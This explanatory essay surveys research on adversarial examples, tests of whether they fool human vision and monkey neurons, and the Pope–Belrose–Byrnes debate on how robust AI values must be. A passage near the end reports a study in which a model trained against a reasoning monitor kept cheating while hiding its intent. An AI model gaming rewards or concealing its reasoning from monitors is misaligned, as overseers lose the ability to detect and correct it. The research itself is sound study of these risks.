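# Do humans have adversarial examples, and what would that mean for the robustness of AI values?

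## What an adversarial example is, and the 2018 experiment that tried them on people

An adversarial example is an input that someone has optimized to cause a system, or a person, to make a mistake. In the best-known cases, an attacker takes a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and makes small, calculated changes to its pixels. The network then mislabels it, often with high confidence. (A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the program's outputs fit a set of examples.) *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term. Its altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals, but a leading network at the time labelled them all "ostrich".

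For some years most researchers assumed that adversarial examples didn't affect people, though nobody had checked thoroughly. Then Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, a team led from Google Brain, reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018) that such images can influence human judgement too. Their result now bears on a dispute about how robust an AI's values need to be. Some argue that if optimized inputs can fool people, and people nevertheless hold values that mostly work, then perhaps an AI's values need not withstand every conceivable attack either. Critics reply that nobody has searched for inputs that would break a person's values with anything like the effort that people will put into finding ones that break an AI's. Both arguments rely on the comparison with people, so the experimental results matter to both.

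### Searching for the wrong answer

An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a probability for each label. A small change to one pixel shifts those probabilities a little, and calculus gives the direction and rate of the shift for every pixel at once. An attacker can use these rates, together called the gradient, to choose how to change the picture without guessing. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives the example of a picture of an airplane. The attacker works out which direction in the space of possible pictures raises the probability of "cat" and changes the picture slightly in that direction, so that the network labels the airplane as a cat. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the network's weights rather than the picture.

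Without a limit the attacker could simply swap the airplane for a cat. So the search has a bound. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the attacker looks for the x′ with the highest probability of "cat" such that

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

The difference between x′ and x is the perturbation, and its size, ε (epsilon), is measured here as the largest change to any pixel. Szegedy and colleagues had used total distance instead, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, uses handwritten digits to show why the largest-change measure became the usual one. A 4 can be a total distance of 2.83 from a 9, but 4.8 from a copy of itself with random noise added, which is still a 4. A limit loose enough to permit the noise would also let an attacker turn the 4 into a 9. Measured by largest pixel change, the noisy copy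 is only 0.3 away, while the 9 is 1.0 away, the full difference between blank paper and ink.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives an arithmetical reason why such small changes have such large effects. The simplest classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. Shifting every value by ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, raises the total by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect grows with the number of pixel values, while the largest change to any one of them stays at ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and if the weights are all of equal size, its typical effect is only εm√n. A colour image 256 pixels square has 196,608 pixel values, so the directed change is more than 400 times as strong as the random one.

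Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method takes one step,

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is the network's error on the correct label and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. With ε at 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, it turned a "panda" into a "gibbon". Later attacks take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each, and pull back any pixel that has strayed beyond the limit.

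### Transfer

All of this requires the network's weights, and nobody has the weights of a brain. An attack on a person is conceivable only because of transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example built against one system to work on another. Szegedy and colleagues noticed transfer at the outset. When they altered images of digits to fool one network and fed them to networks of different design, those networks' error rates ranged from 2% to 87%. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a contest between attackers and defenders, gives a similar range, from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the networks and the data. An attacker who can't see inside a target can therefore train a substitute and build examples against it that may also fool the target.

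Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer an explanation for why the same perturbation can fool different networks. Image collections contain patterns that predict the label but are easily disturbed by small changes. Because these patterns are in the data, separately trained networks learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that disturbs a pattern for one network disturbs it for the others. If this is right, there is some reason to expect an effect on people, whose visual systems also learned from the visible world, although people may put little weight on those particular patterns.

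Causing a mistake is also easier than choosing which mistake. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found many images that made a second network err, but images designed to produce a particular wrong label almost never produced that label in the second network. The chosen label transferred much more often when they optimized the images against several networks at once. When they aimed only for an error of any kind, images optimized against four networks reduced a fifth network's accuracy to 6% or less.

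Elsayed and colleagues noticed that as they designed attacks to fool more networks at once, an altered image of a cat began to look faintly doglike to people, whereas perturbations against a single network usually look like meaningless texture. They took this as a clue that adversarial examples might transfer to people.

### What counts as a mistake

Elsayed and colleagues adopt OpenAI's definition of an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. They stress that a mistake is a departure from the correct answer, which may differ from the human one. A program that identifies prime numbers, for example, should be checked against the actual primes rather than a person's hurried guesses. If human judgement were the standard, people could never be wrong, and human adversarial examples would be impossible by definition. The researchers also stress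 that the perturbation may be perceptible. Changing a person's classification means changing what the person perceives, so requiring the perturbation to be imperceptible would also rule out human adversarial examples by definition.

Goodfellow, who coined the term, admits that the field has no standard definition. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes adversarial examples as natural-looking inputs that look identical to the originals. The images in the 2018 experiment would not meet that definition. Goodfellow also includes inputs that are meant to cause a mistake but fail to. His usage is useful here because an image still counts as an adversarial example when a person answers correctly, so one can ask how often people err on such images.

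The harder problem is to say what the right answer is. A number is prime or it isn't. An altered photograph no longer records any real scene, so there is no animal to go back and check. Elsayed and colleagues deal with this by assumption: the label that people gave the clean photograph stays correct, because the perturbation is too small to change the true class. This seems safe when pixels move by one or two intensity levels out of 255, and less safe as the limit rises. One of their images began as a cat and looks like a dog even on long inspection, and they themselves ask whether it is objectively a dog or a cat that fools people. An attack that adds doglike features may be deceiving the viewer, or it may be producing a poor picture of a dog. They suggest mathematics questions as a cleaner test. (Values are worse off than vision in this respect, since they come with no clean original from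 which to copy the label.)

### Ten networks and 38 people

The photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 narrow categories such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever". The researchers merged some of these into six familiar classes and paired them: cats with dogs, spiders with snakes, broccoli with cabbage. For each photograph they searched for a perturbation that would move ten networks at once toward the other class in the pair. The attack combined the ten outputs by their geometric mean, so a single network that gave the target class a very low probability lowered the whole score sharply. Each step changed pixels by 2 intensity levels, and no pixel could end up more than 32 levels from its original value on the 0 to 255 scale. The researchers then kept only the images that worked on all ten networks.

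The researchers put a layer in front of each network to imitate the eye. It kept the centre of the image sharp and blurred the rest increasingly toward the edges, with the amount of blur calculated from the viewing distance and screen size. This was meant to stop the attack from relying on fine detail that a viewer's retina would discard. The layer may not have mattered much, because *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by an overlapping team, did not detect a reliably strong gain from it.

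A limit of 32 levels is large by the field's standards. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) surveyed 330 people and used a limit of 8 out of 255 for its "highly perturbed" sample image. Elsayed and colleagues wanted perturbations that people could notice on the screen but that were still small compared with the full range of intensities.

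The 38 participants sat 61 centimetres from a monitor in a dim room. A cross appeared for between half a second and a second, then a photograph for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), then ten high-contrast random patterns, known as masks, for 20 milliseconds each. The participant pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The photographs appeared only briefly because people with time to look make almost no errors on them, and a small effect would be hard to detect in near-perfect scores. The short exposure and the masks also leave the brain little time for more than one pass over the image. This limits feedback in the visual system and makes human vision more like the networks, where signals run in only one direction.

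Each session mixed four kinds of image, including clean photographs as a baseline and adversarial ones perturbed toward the other class. If people made more errors on the adversarial images than on the clean ones, that would be weak evidence that adversarial perturbations fool people, because any smudging makes a photograph harder to recognize.

For that reason the researchers included flipped images, in which they turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it. The amount and texture of the noise stay the same, but the noise no longer lines up with the picture. Flipped perturbations rarely fool networks. Two networks that had not been used to find the perturbations put between 57% and 89% of the adversarial images in the target class, but at most 1.5% of the flipped ones. One of the two was adversarially trained, meaning that its training had included adversarial examples to help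 it resist them, but it did no better than the other. If people make more errors on adversarial images than on flipped ones, the amount of noise cannot be the reason.

The location of the noise could still affect participants' answers. The unflipped perturbation might happen to cover the dog's muzzle, while the flipped version covers the carpet. The "false" condition addresses this by showing an image from neither class, such as an airplane, so that both available answers are wrong. The image was perturbed toward "dog" or "cat", with a slightly higher limit of 40 levels. Participants should choose evenly between the two answers if the perturbation only hides detail, but favor its target class if it carries some content of its own.

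### What the participants did

In all three groups, people picked the targeted class more often than the 50% expected by chance. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables. People also answered faster in the groups with a larger bias, which fits with greater confidence. The bias toward the targeted class is the study's best evidence that the perturbations steered people toward a particular answer rather than merely confusing them.

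When people could choose the correct answer, the effect was real but modest. In the table, p is the probability of a gap in average accuracy at least as large as the one observed if turning the perturbation upside down made no difference. The last column shows how one of the outside networks responded to the same adversarial images.

| Group | People less accurate on adversarial than on flipped images | p | Adversarial images that the network put in the target class |
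| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pets | 22 of 35 | below 0.001 | 87% |
| Hazards | 16 of 24 | 0.05 | 85% |
| Vegetables | 23 of 32 | below 0.001 | 57% |

Roughly a third of the participants did no worse on the adversarial images. Experiment 1 of Veerabadran and colleagues is the better source for the average size of the effect, but it is a new analysis of the 2018 data and adds no independent support. The 38 participants and the group sizes are the same, and a note on data availability confirms that the experiment first appeared in the 2018 paper. Across the three groups, error rates were 4 to 9 percentage points higher on adversarial images than on flipped ones (95% confidence interval). The networks changed their answers most of the time. Elsayed concluded in the slides for a talk, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human* (2018), that even people in a hurry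 are much more robust than the networks.

A reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper in 2018, objected that people might have made the errors because cats and dogs look alike at a glance. That might explain some of the errors, but the resemblance should raise errors on flipped images just as much, and it has no obvious bearing on which answer people favor when the picture shows an airplane.

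The two-button design is a more serious weakness. A participant who saw only a blur, or some third animal, still had to press "cat" or "dog". As Veerabadran and colleagues point out, the extra errors may mean only that the perturbations made a dog less clear. The false condition partly answers this objection, but its perturbations were stronger and had no right answer to compete with. The interface in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) includes a "Cannot tell" button because forced choice mixes recognition with lucky guesses.

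### Unlimited time

Elsayed and colleagues report that when people could look for as long as they liked, the true class stayed obvious in most cases. In the slides, Elsayed wrote that the transfer "mostly vanishes" with long viewing. Four of the six people who glimpsed one altered spider called it a snake, but none of the 13 who examined it at leisure in an email survey did. One exception is the cat that keeps looking like a dog.

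When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people online the cat-and-dog task without a time limit, the participants still misclassified 13.5% of the adversarial images, compared with 8.9% of the controls. Most answers were correct, but the 4.6-point gap is at least as large as the low end of the estimate for brief glimpses. The researchers interpret the gap as a sign that perturbations of this size partly obscure the features that distinguish cats from dogs. If so, obscured features also caused some of the original effect. Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller perturbations in their later experiments.

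Elsayed and colleagues give two explanations for why people are harder to fool when they have more time. They think it likely that slower processing makes people more robust, because feedback within the visual system and deliberate thought correct the errors of the first pass. If so, networks with feedback should also be harder to fool. But it is also possible that these particular attacks don't transfer to slower processing, because the images weren't optimized against anything like it. In that case, more brainlike networks might yield images that fool people however long they look. Both explanations predict that the effect fades with time, so the 2018 results don't show which is right. A better test would optimize images against networks with feedback, which all ten networks in the experiment lacked.

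## What later experiments found in human and monkey vision

The 2018 experiment left it unclear whether adversarial examples affect people who have time to look. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this with a question that had no correct answer. In their Experiments 2 to 4, each with about 390 people online, two versions of one photograph stayed on the screen until the participant chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The versions differed only in their perturbations, so the photograph's obvious content couldn't guide the choice. The perturbations changed each pixel by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels out of 255, compared with 32 in 2018.

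In Experiment 2 the photograph did show a cat. The researchers perturbed one copy to make networks more confident of "cat" and the other to make them less confident. Participants might have preferred the "more cat" copy only because it looked sharper. In Experiment 3 the researchers started from pictures of other things, perturbed one copy toward "cat", and gave the other copy the same perturbation flipped left to right. Participants might simply have picked the copy that looked more distorted, though a control experiment suggested that they didn't. In Experiment 4 the researchers perturbed the two copies toward different classes. One copy of an omelette, for instance, might be perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". In some blocks the researchers asked which copy looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. People's answers changed with the question,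 which neither sharpness nor distortion can explain.

In all three experiments, participants' choices shifted in the same direction as the networks'. Across the four perturbation sizes, the shift from the 50% expected by chance was 3 to 5 percentage points in Experiment 2 and 5 to 7 in the other two (95% confidence intervals). Even perturbations limited to 2 levels had a reliable but tiny effect. At that size, participants in Experiment 4 made the predicted choice 52% of the time. A network that was not used to make the images made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time.

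A shift in which picture people choose is weaker evidence than a change in what they see. Someone who sees an omelette in both pictures still has to pick one, and with nothing else to go on, a very faint resemblance to a cat can tip the choice. We can't tell from the result how far that resemblance falls short of seeing a cat. If the perturbation decided 4% of choices and the rest were coin tosses, we would get the observed figure of 52% (4% plus half of the remaining 96%). By the same arithmetic, the perturbation would decide about 71% of the network's choices. Participants also made few errors when they classified single images, even at a limit of 16 levels. People were not mistaking omelettes for cats, but human vision does register these perturbations, and in the same direction as the networks.

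### Guessing what a network would answer

Another drawback of forced choices is that the result depends on the answers the experimenter offers. Two teams disagreed about this. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, worked largely with "fooling" images, which are abstract patterns, not based on any photograph, that a network confidently labels as everyday objects. They showed 48 of these patterns to 200 people and asked them to pick the label a machine had given, with a random label from the set as the alternative. People picked the machine's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. In another experiment, all 48 labels appeared at once, and 88% of participants still chose the network's label more often than chance would predict. The results were similar when the researchers didn't mention machines and just asked people what the pattern was.

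Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalyzed Zhou and Firestone's data. Someone guessing at random among 48 labels for 48 images would get one match on average. Zhou and Firestone had therefore counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of people guessing at random would pass this test. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% by chance, and none of the 335 people in the two versions of the experiment matched it on as many as half.

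Dujmović and colleagues then gave people harder alternatives to choose from. The network labels one pattern, a fluorescent orange curve, "volcano". That is a sensible guess when the other options are random labels, but not when they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which suit an orange curve just as well. Over ten such patterns, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the other three labels were random and 28.5% when those labels also suited the pattern, with chance at 25%. The network was more than 99% confident in its answers with all 1,000 of its labels available. The researchers also made their own patterns, which resembled television static, and people did no better than chance on any of them.

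The researchers picked the competitive labels by hand to defeat guessing, so neither 28.5% nor 74% is a natural rate of agreement. But the drop suggests that people agreed with the machine by using colour and rough shape to rule out labels that didn't fit, which requires much less than seeing a volcano in the pattern. Whichever team is right, these results are weak evidence about whether humans have adversarial examples, because working out what a machine would call a pattern isn't the same as being fooled by it.

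### Attacks on a monkey's neurons

Behind a person's answer is a visual system that may be more, or less, sensitive than the answer suggests. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations*, measured that sensitivity directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that supports object recognition. Each site picks up the activity of several neurons. For a site whose firing rate in response to image x is r(x), they defined sensitivity as

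s(x, ε) = the maximum of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| over all perturbations δ with total distance at most ε.

They averaged this over many images, then divided by the standard deviation of the site's response to ordinary photographs. A score of 1 means that the worst perturbation changes the site's response about as much as that response typically varies between photographs. The division also allows the same scale to be used for artificial networks, whose units don't fire in spikes per second.

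Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, and turning a single pixel from black to white is a distance of 1.73. At a distance of 1, people judging whether two images were identical were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Yet perturbations of this size measurably changed the firing of the monkey's neurons. The neurons were still about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, which fits the usual belief that biological vision is robust. Surprisingly, units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's neurons.

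The monkey's score is a lower bound because the measure is defined by the worst possible perturbation, and nobody can try every perturbation on an animal. With an artificial network, the researchers could follow the gradient through the actual weights and keep the best of 100 attempts. For the monkey, they had to follow the gradient through a model of its neurons, and errors in the model weakened the attack. The worst perturbation must produce at least as large a change as the one they found, so better attacks on the monkey could only widen the gap in the networks' favour.

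The experiment gives some idea of how much attacks designed with a poor model can underestimate the sensitivity of neurons. Guo and colleagues began with an adversarially trained network and fitted it to the recording sites. Each day they showed the monkey clean and perturbed images, and overnight they retrained the model on the responses and designed new attacks. Between the second day and the sixth, as the data grew from about 20,000 samples to 100,000, the effect of perturbations at a distance of 1 grew 2.7-fold. The effect grew because the model had improved, not because the monkey had become more fragile. Had the researchers stopped on the second day, they would have overestimated how robust its neurons were. The small effects found in people may likewise understate human sensitivity, since the networks used to make those images had never been fitted to anyone's brain.

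Neuroscientists often describe a site in this part of the brain by the kind of object that excites it most, but the attacks cast doubt on those descriptions too. The researchers took pictures from the categories that a site responded to least and perturbed them to raise its firing. At a total distance of about 4, the average response matched the response to the site's preferred categories. At 10, it averaged 310 spikes per second over 17 sites, compared with 216 for the preferred categories. An altered picture of a dog, for example, could excite a site more than the categories it supposedly preferred, and the altered pictures usually looked nothing like those categories.

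Monkeys and people seem to recognize objects reliably even though their neurons are easily disturbed. Guo and colleagues suggest that object recognition may not be robust, and that nobody has attacked it well enough to find out. Alternatively, a later stage of processing may correct the errors, perhaps by pooling many neurons whose disturbances cancel out.

### Changing what people report

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), from the same laboratory at MIT, took up the first possibility in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They showed 119 people online a picture for 200 milliseconds, with no mask after it, and asked them to choose among nine categories such as dog, frog, bird and crab. Having nine choices guides the answer much less than having two, and participants who still saw the original animal could say so. The researchers built the perturbations with an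 ordinary network and with versions of it adversarially trained at different strengths.

The effect on people depended strongly on the network used to build the perturbations. At a total distance of 30, perturbations built with the ordinary network barely affected people. With an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer named the animal in the original picture. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target category, up to the same distance, had no effect. The disruption was much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it did not depend on a brief glimpse. However, it took about twice the perturbation to reduce people's accuracy as much as that of a second adversarially trained network.

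One likely reason is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fragile patterns that people ignore. To change such a network's answer with only a small edit to the image, an attacker has to alter features that also matter to people. If so, earlier experimenters found people hard to fool partly because they searched for adversarial images using networks that relied on patterns people ignore.

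It is harder to say whether these people made a mistake. A change of 30 is small in one sense, since two typical photographs are about 130 apart on this measure, and random noise of that size doesn't change people's answers. The 2018 limit of 32 levels per pixel was larger, at a total distance of 48.7 by Guo and colleagues' conversion. But a limit on total distance, unlike a limit on each pixel, lets an attacker concentrate the whole change in one part of the picture. Guo and colleagues also cite Tramèr and others, who found that above 20 an attacker can fool people just by pasting in an object, without any model of vision. When Gaziv and colleagues started from meaningless random noise, people named the target category 70% of the time, more often than with photographs. Noise contains no animal to disguise, so the perturbation itself must have supplied something that looked like the target.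 Some of the 90% may therefore be people correctly reporting a bird that a network had drawn over a dog. The result is still far stronger evidence that perception changed than the 52% of Veerabadran and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence of error.

### Steering neurons, and knowing the target

Attacks on neurons have become far more precise since 2025. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to raise the activity of chosen sites in three monkeys without disturbing the neighbouring ones. The researchers recorded responses on one day, fitted an adversarially trained network overnight and showed the monkeys perturbed images the next day. On average, the intended change was 2.7 times the standard deviation of a site's normal response and about two and a half times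 as large as the side effects. In one demonstration, they used sequences of perturbed snapshots to make six sites respond in a pattern that spelled out the MIT logo when plotted as a grid.

The researchers had to compute a new perturbation for each picture, because their model predicted that no fixed perturbation would work across pictures. The model also overestimated how much control the perturbations would have over the monkeys' neurons. To find out why, the researchers ran a simulation in which units from the model itself replaced the monkey's neurons, so that only the fitting could cause errors. Efficiency was still about a fifth of what the fitted model had predicted. An attacker with the right kind of model can evidently still lose most of the effect through imperfect knowledge of the individual.

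They didn't test what the monkeys saw. The altered pictures looked almost unchanged to humans, and the researchers suggest that many different states of these neurons may correspond to much the same perception. If so, a large effect on neurons may have little or no effect on what an animal sees, which would partly resolve the puzzle that Guo and colleagues raised. Activity in this region can still affect perception. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) reports that electrical stimulation at sites chosen with a model produced perceptual changes in two macaques during a recognition task. But that required electrodes in the brain, and an image that excites the same neurons may not change perception.

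Two models can predict neurons' responses to photographs about equally well and still differ in how well they can be used to control those neurons. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed this with an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, both fitted to a monkey's neurons. The researchers used each network to make images meant to raise or lower a recording site's firing in even steps. The correlation between intended and actual firing was 0.855 with the adversarially trained network and 0.470 with the ordinary one. In a second monkey, the figures were 0.711 and 0.308. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) similarly found that networks that predicted human brain scans equally well differed greatly in how easily a perturbation too faint for people to notice could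 upset their predictions, although this study attacked only the models and not people's brains.

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for why a model can accurately predict a neuron's responses to ordinary images and still be a poor guide for an attack. A simple model predicts the response as w·x, the sum of the image's features x multiplied by fitted weights w. Natural photographs hardly vary in some of these features, especially fine detail, so large errors in the corresponding weights barely affect the predictions. But someone who wants to drive the neuron changes the image in the direction of w, including its errors, so much of the change goes into detail that the real neuron doesn't respond to.

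Individual differences matter in people too. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tuned networks to 18 participants, using only 500 answers from each. They then generated ambiguous handwritten digits that one member of a pair should read as, for example, a 3 and the other as a 7. Compared with digits made without this tuning, the pairs split between the two intended readings only about 3% more often. When they did split, each person took the reading meant for them about 12% more often. The gain is modest, and the digits were generated from scratch rather than made by slightly changing a clear original.

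Even adversarially trained networks only roughly approximate human vision. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four of the best and generated 1,008 images on which two of them confidently disagreed, with one choosing "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On the images designed to make it disagree with another network, each network predicted people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority judgement of other participants predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

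The design partly explains this. The two networks give opposite answers on every image, so a person must agree with exactly one of them, and the four networks' average could only have been 50%. But a network that classified images as people do could have scored in the eighties, with the others scoring lower, and none did. The four did better on images aimed at other networks, scoring 64.6% to 72.0%. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other adversarially trained networks that had not been used to make the images. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 were no closer to human judgement.

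These images were not small perturbations of photographs, and adversarial training only constrains a network's behavior close to the photographs it learned from. So the result doesn't contradict the 2023 experiment, where the same kind of network was good at predicting the effects of small changes. It does mean that every attack on human vision so far has relied on a model with large errors. More accurate models might expose weaknesses that current ones miss, as happened with the monkey's neurons over six days. They might also show that people have fewer weaknesses to find. Reznik and colleagues point out that individuals may have vulnerabilities peculiar to them, which stay hidden because targeting one person directly is so difficult.

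### From pictures to choices

All of these experiments concern what people see. The closest test of what people choose comes from *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020), which used much the same method. The researchers trained a neural network on records of people performing a simple task until it could predict their next choice. A second network, the adversary, then learned by trial and error to steer the first network's choices. Finally, the researchers used the adversary on real people.

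In one task, people chose repeatedly between two options, and before each choice the adversary decided which options would pay. It had to give both options the same number of rewards overall, which served the same purpose as a limit on perturbation size. People still chose the option the adversary steered them towards about 70% of the time, largely because it placed many of the other option's rewards at moments when they were unlikely to choose that option. In a second task, the adversary ordered the signals so that people more often pressed a button when they should have held back. In a third, it played the partner in an investment game, and the researchers could train it either to increase its own earnings or to even out the two players' earnings.

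This is closer than a photograph of a cat to the kind of manipulation that might threaten a person's values. But the participants in the reward task wanted rewards throughout, and the adversary exploited only how they learned where to find them.

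## The case that values can work without being fully robust

*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Quintin Pope, 2023) considers inputs that would make a decent person behave badly, not just mislead them about how to get what they want. Pope works on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the values people intend. The essay responds to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope put the risk at around 5%.

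The argument about robustness fills only a few paragraphs of a long essay. It runs as follows:

1. For any person, however moral, some sensory input would make that person act badly. Pope's examples are extreme pain, starvation and exhaustion.
2. We don't conclude from this that all humans are misaligned.
3. So an AI can be aligned without being perfectly robust.
4. What matters is whether a system, human or AI, steers towards or away from the inputs that would break its values. People don't want to be tortured into betraying their morals, and they take precautions.
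5. An AI that knows it is vulnerable, and wants to avoid successful attacks, will take precautions too.
6. It is far easier to give an AI this kind of meta-preference, a preference about its own values, than to make it immune to every possible attack.

The conclusion that alignment can't require perfect robustness seems right, but it rules out very little. Someone could accept it and still want an AI to withstand all but one attack in a billion. We also forgive people who would crack under torture partly because torture is rare and one person who cracks can usually do only limited harm. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claims about steering.

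Steering away from an input requires recognizing it. Everyone knows what torture is, and its victims usually still know that betrayal is wrong, so it works by coercion rather than by causing a mistake. The perturbed photographs were harder to recognize as a threat. The smallest perturbations shifted people's choices by a point or two, and even a participant who badly wanted not to be influenced would have had little to help them notice the change. Some precautions don't depend on spotting the attack, such as sleeping on a decision or asking a friend, and an AI could adopt similar ones. But a meta-preference protects much better against dangers that are easy to recognize.

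### Whether training has an adversary

Yudkowsky recommends a "security mindset", the habit of assuming that someone will find and exploit any weakness in a design. Pope thinks this habit is misleading for training an AI to have good values, because training usually involves no intelligent adversary. A security system that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. A training method that produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time doesn't decay in this way, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, doesn't adapt to defeat it. Pope also thinks neural networks tolerate changes better than secure systems do. Swapping two nearby layers of a language model does little harm, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it.

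Pope allows for two kinds of adversary. The first is users of a released model, some of whom will search for inputs that make it misbehave, as they did with ChatGPT. Pope says that ChatGPT itself doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards its own weak points. The second is the AI itself, if training goes badly enough. Pope replies that the possibility of a hostile AI in the future doesn't make today's training adversarial, and that researchers should aim not to create one in the first place. Yudkowsky shares that aim, as Pope acknowledges, but thinks it is much harder to achieve.

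However, an optimizer can find the gaps in a check without intelligence or ill will. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and others used a monitor to check a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When they made the monitor part of the training reward and optimized hard, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intent. Training had rewarded whatever got past the monitor, which lost much of its value, like Pope's security system. So Pope's 99% may hold for a method that developers use once and check independently, but not for one whose checks are part of what the AI learns to satisfy.

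### Belrose on manipulation, Byrnes on upbringing

A few months after Pope, the AI researcher Nora Belrose came to a similar view of robustness in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Jailbreaks are prompts that manipulate a chatbot into saying something its developers tried to prevent. Belrose argues that people who cite them as proof of misalignment are confusing alignment with adversarial robustness. Under a definition Belrose borrows from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, an assistant is aligned with someone if it is trying its hardest to do what that person wants. Such an assistant can still be manipulated, as even the best people can. People do their best to avoid being manipulated in catastrophic ways, and Belrose expects an aligned AI to do the same.

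Belrose also argues that too much robustness can do harm, because an AI that is always on guard may come to treat its users as enemies. One example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which told a user, "My rules are more important than not harming you". The other is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which leaves an astronaut to die to protect its mission. These examples illustrate the failure but are poor evidence that robustness causes it, because HAL is fictional and Bing Chat's hostility could have had other causes.

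The argument about torture and steering is Pope's alone. He and Belrose later wrote "AI is easy to control", an essay that put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. They argue that jailbreaks are a way for people to control an AI, since the user is making it do what the user wants. That point is about who controls the AI and doesn't show whether its values would survive an attack. They also argue that AIs will learn human values easily, and part of their evidence is how well raising children works, even though it is a much cruder process.

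Pope had already argued against the security mindset by calling it a terrible way to raise children with good values. Belrose's essay develops the comparison with parenting in a passage that the joint essay repeats. Parents can't observe or edit the connections in a child's brain. They have only role models, rewards and punishments, yet most people absorb their culture's values and turn out reasonably kind. Developers can inspect and adjust every weight in a network, so they should be able to do better.

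Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, replies that this passage mixes up two stories. In one, parents and society gradually shape children into kind adults. In the other, children have evolved drives that make them want to fit in, imitate others and care about people. Byrnes leans towards the second, and thinks crediting upbringing with kindness is almost as absurd as crediting it with four-chambered hearts, though parents can certainly do damage, for instance by starving or isolating a child. Byrnes guesses that the drives behind compassion would take hundreds of lines of code to write out, but nobody knows what those lines are. Today's training doesn't copy these drives either. Developers train a reward model to predict what human adults approve of, and that approval is only a distant product of the drives.

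Pope argues in the 2023 essay that genes influence a person's values through the brain's reward circuits but don't set those values directly. Pope and Byrnes disagree about how much these circuits shape values. If Byrnes is right, humans still show that imperfectly robust values can work, but they are much weaker evidence that developers know how to produce either such values or the wish to protect them.

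Byrnes also objects that the joint essay's evidence comes from large language models, and that a future AI might learn more as a brain does, constantly changing its weights. A safety test of such an AI could be out of date as soon as the AI learned something new. Belrose answered that the arguments require only that developers can adjust the weights directly, and that testers could let the AI keep learning during the test. Pope's claim that people aren't perfectly robust doesn't depend on language models, but the claim that meta-preferences are easy to instil does, because Pope's evidence for it came from two of them.

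### Wanting the score and wanting the thing

Wanting to avoid bad inputs would not help an agent much if it was also searching for them. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argues that some designs would make an AI search for bad inputs, and that a different kind of design would not.

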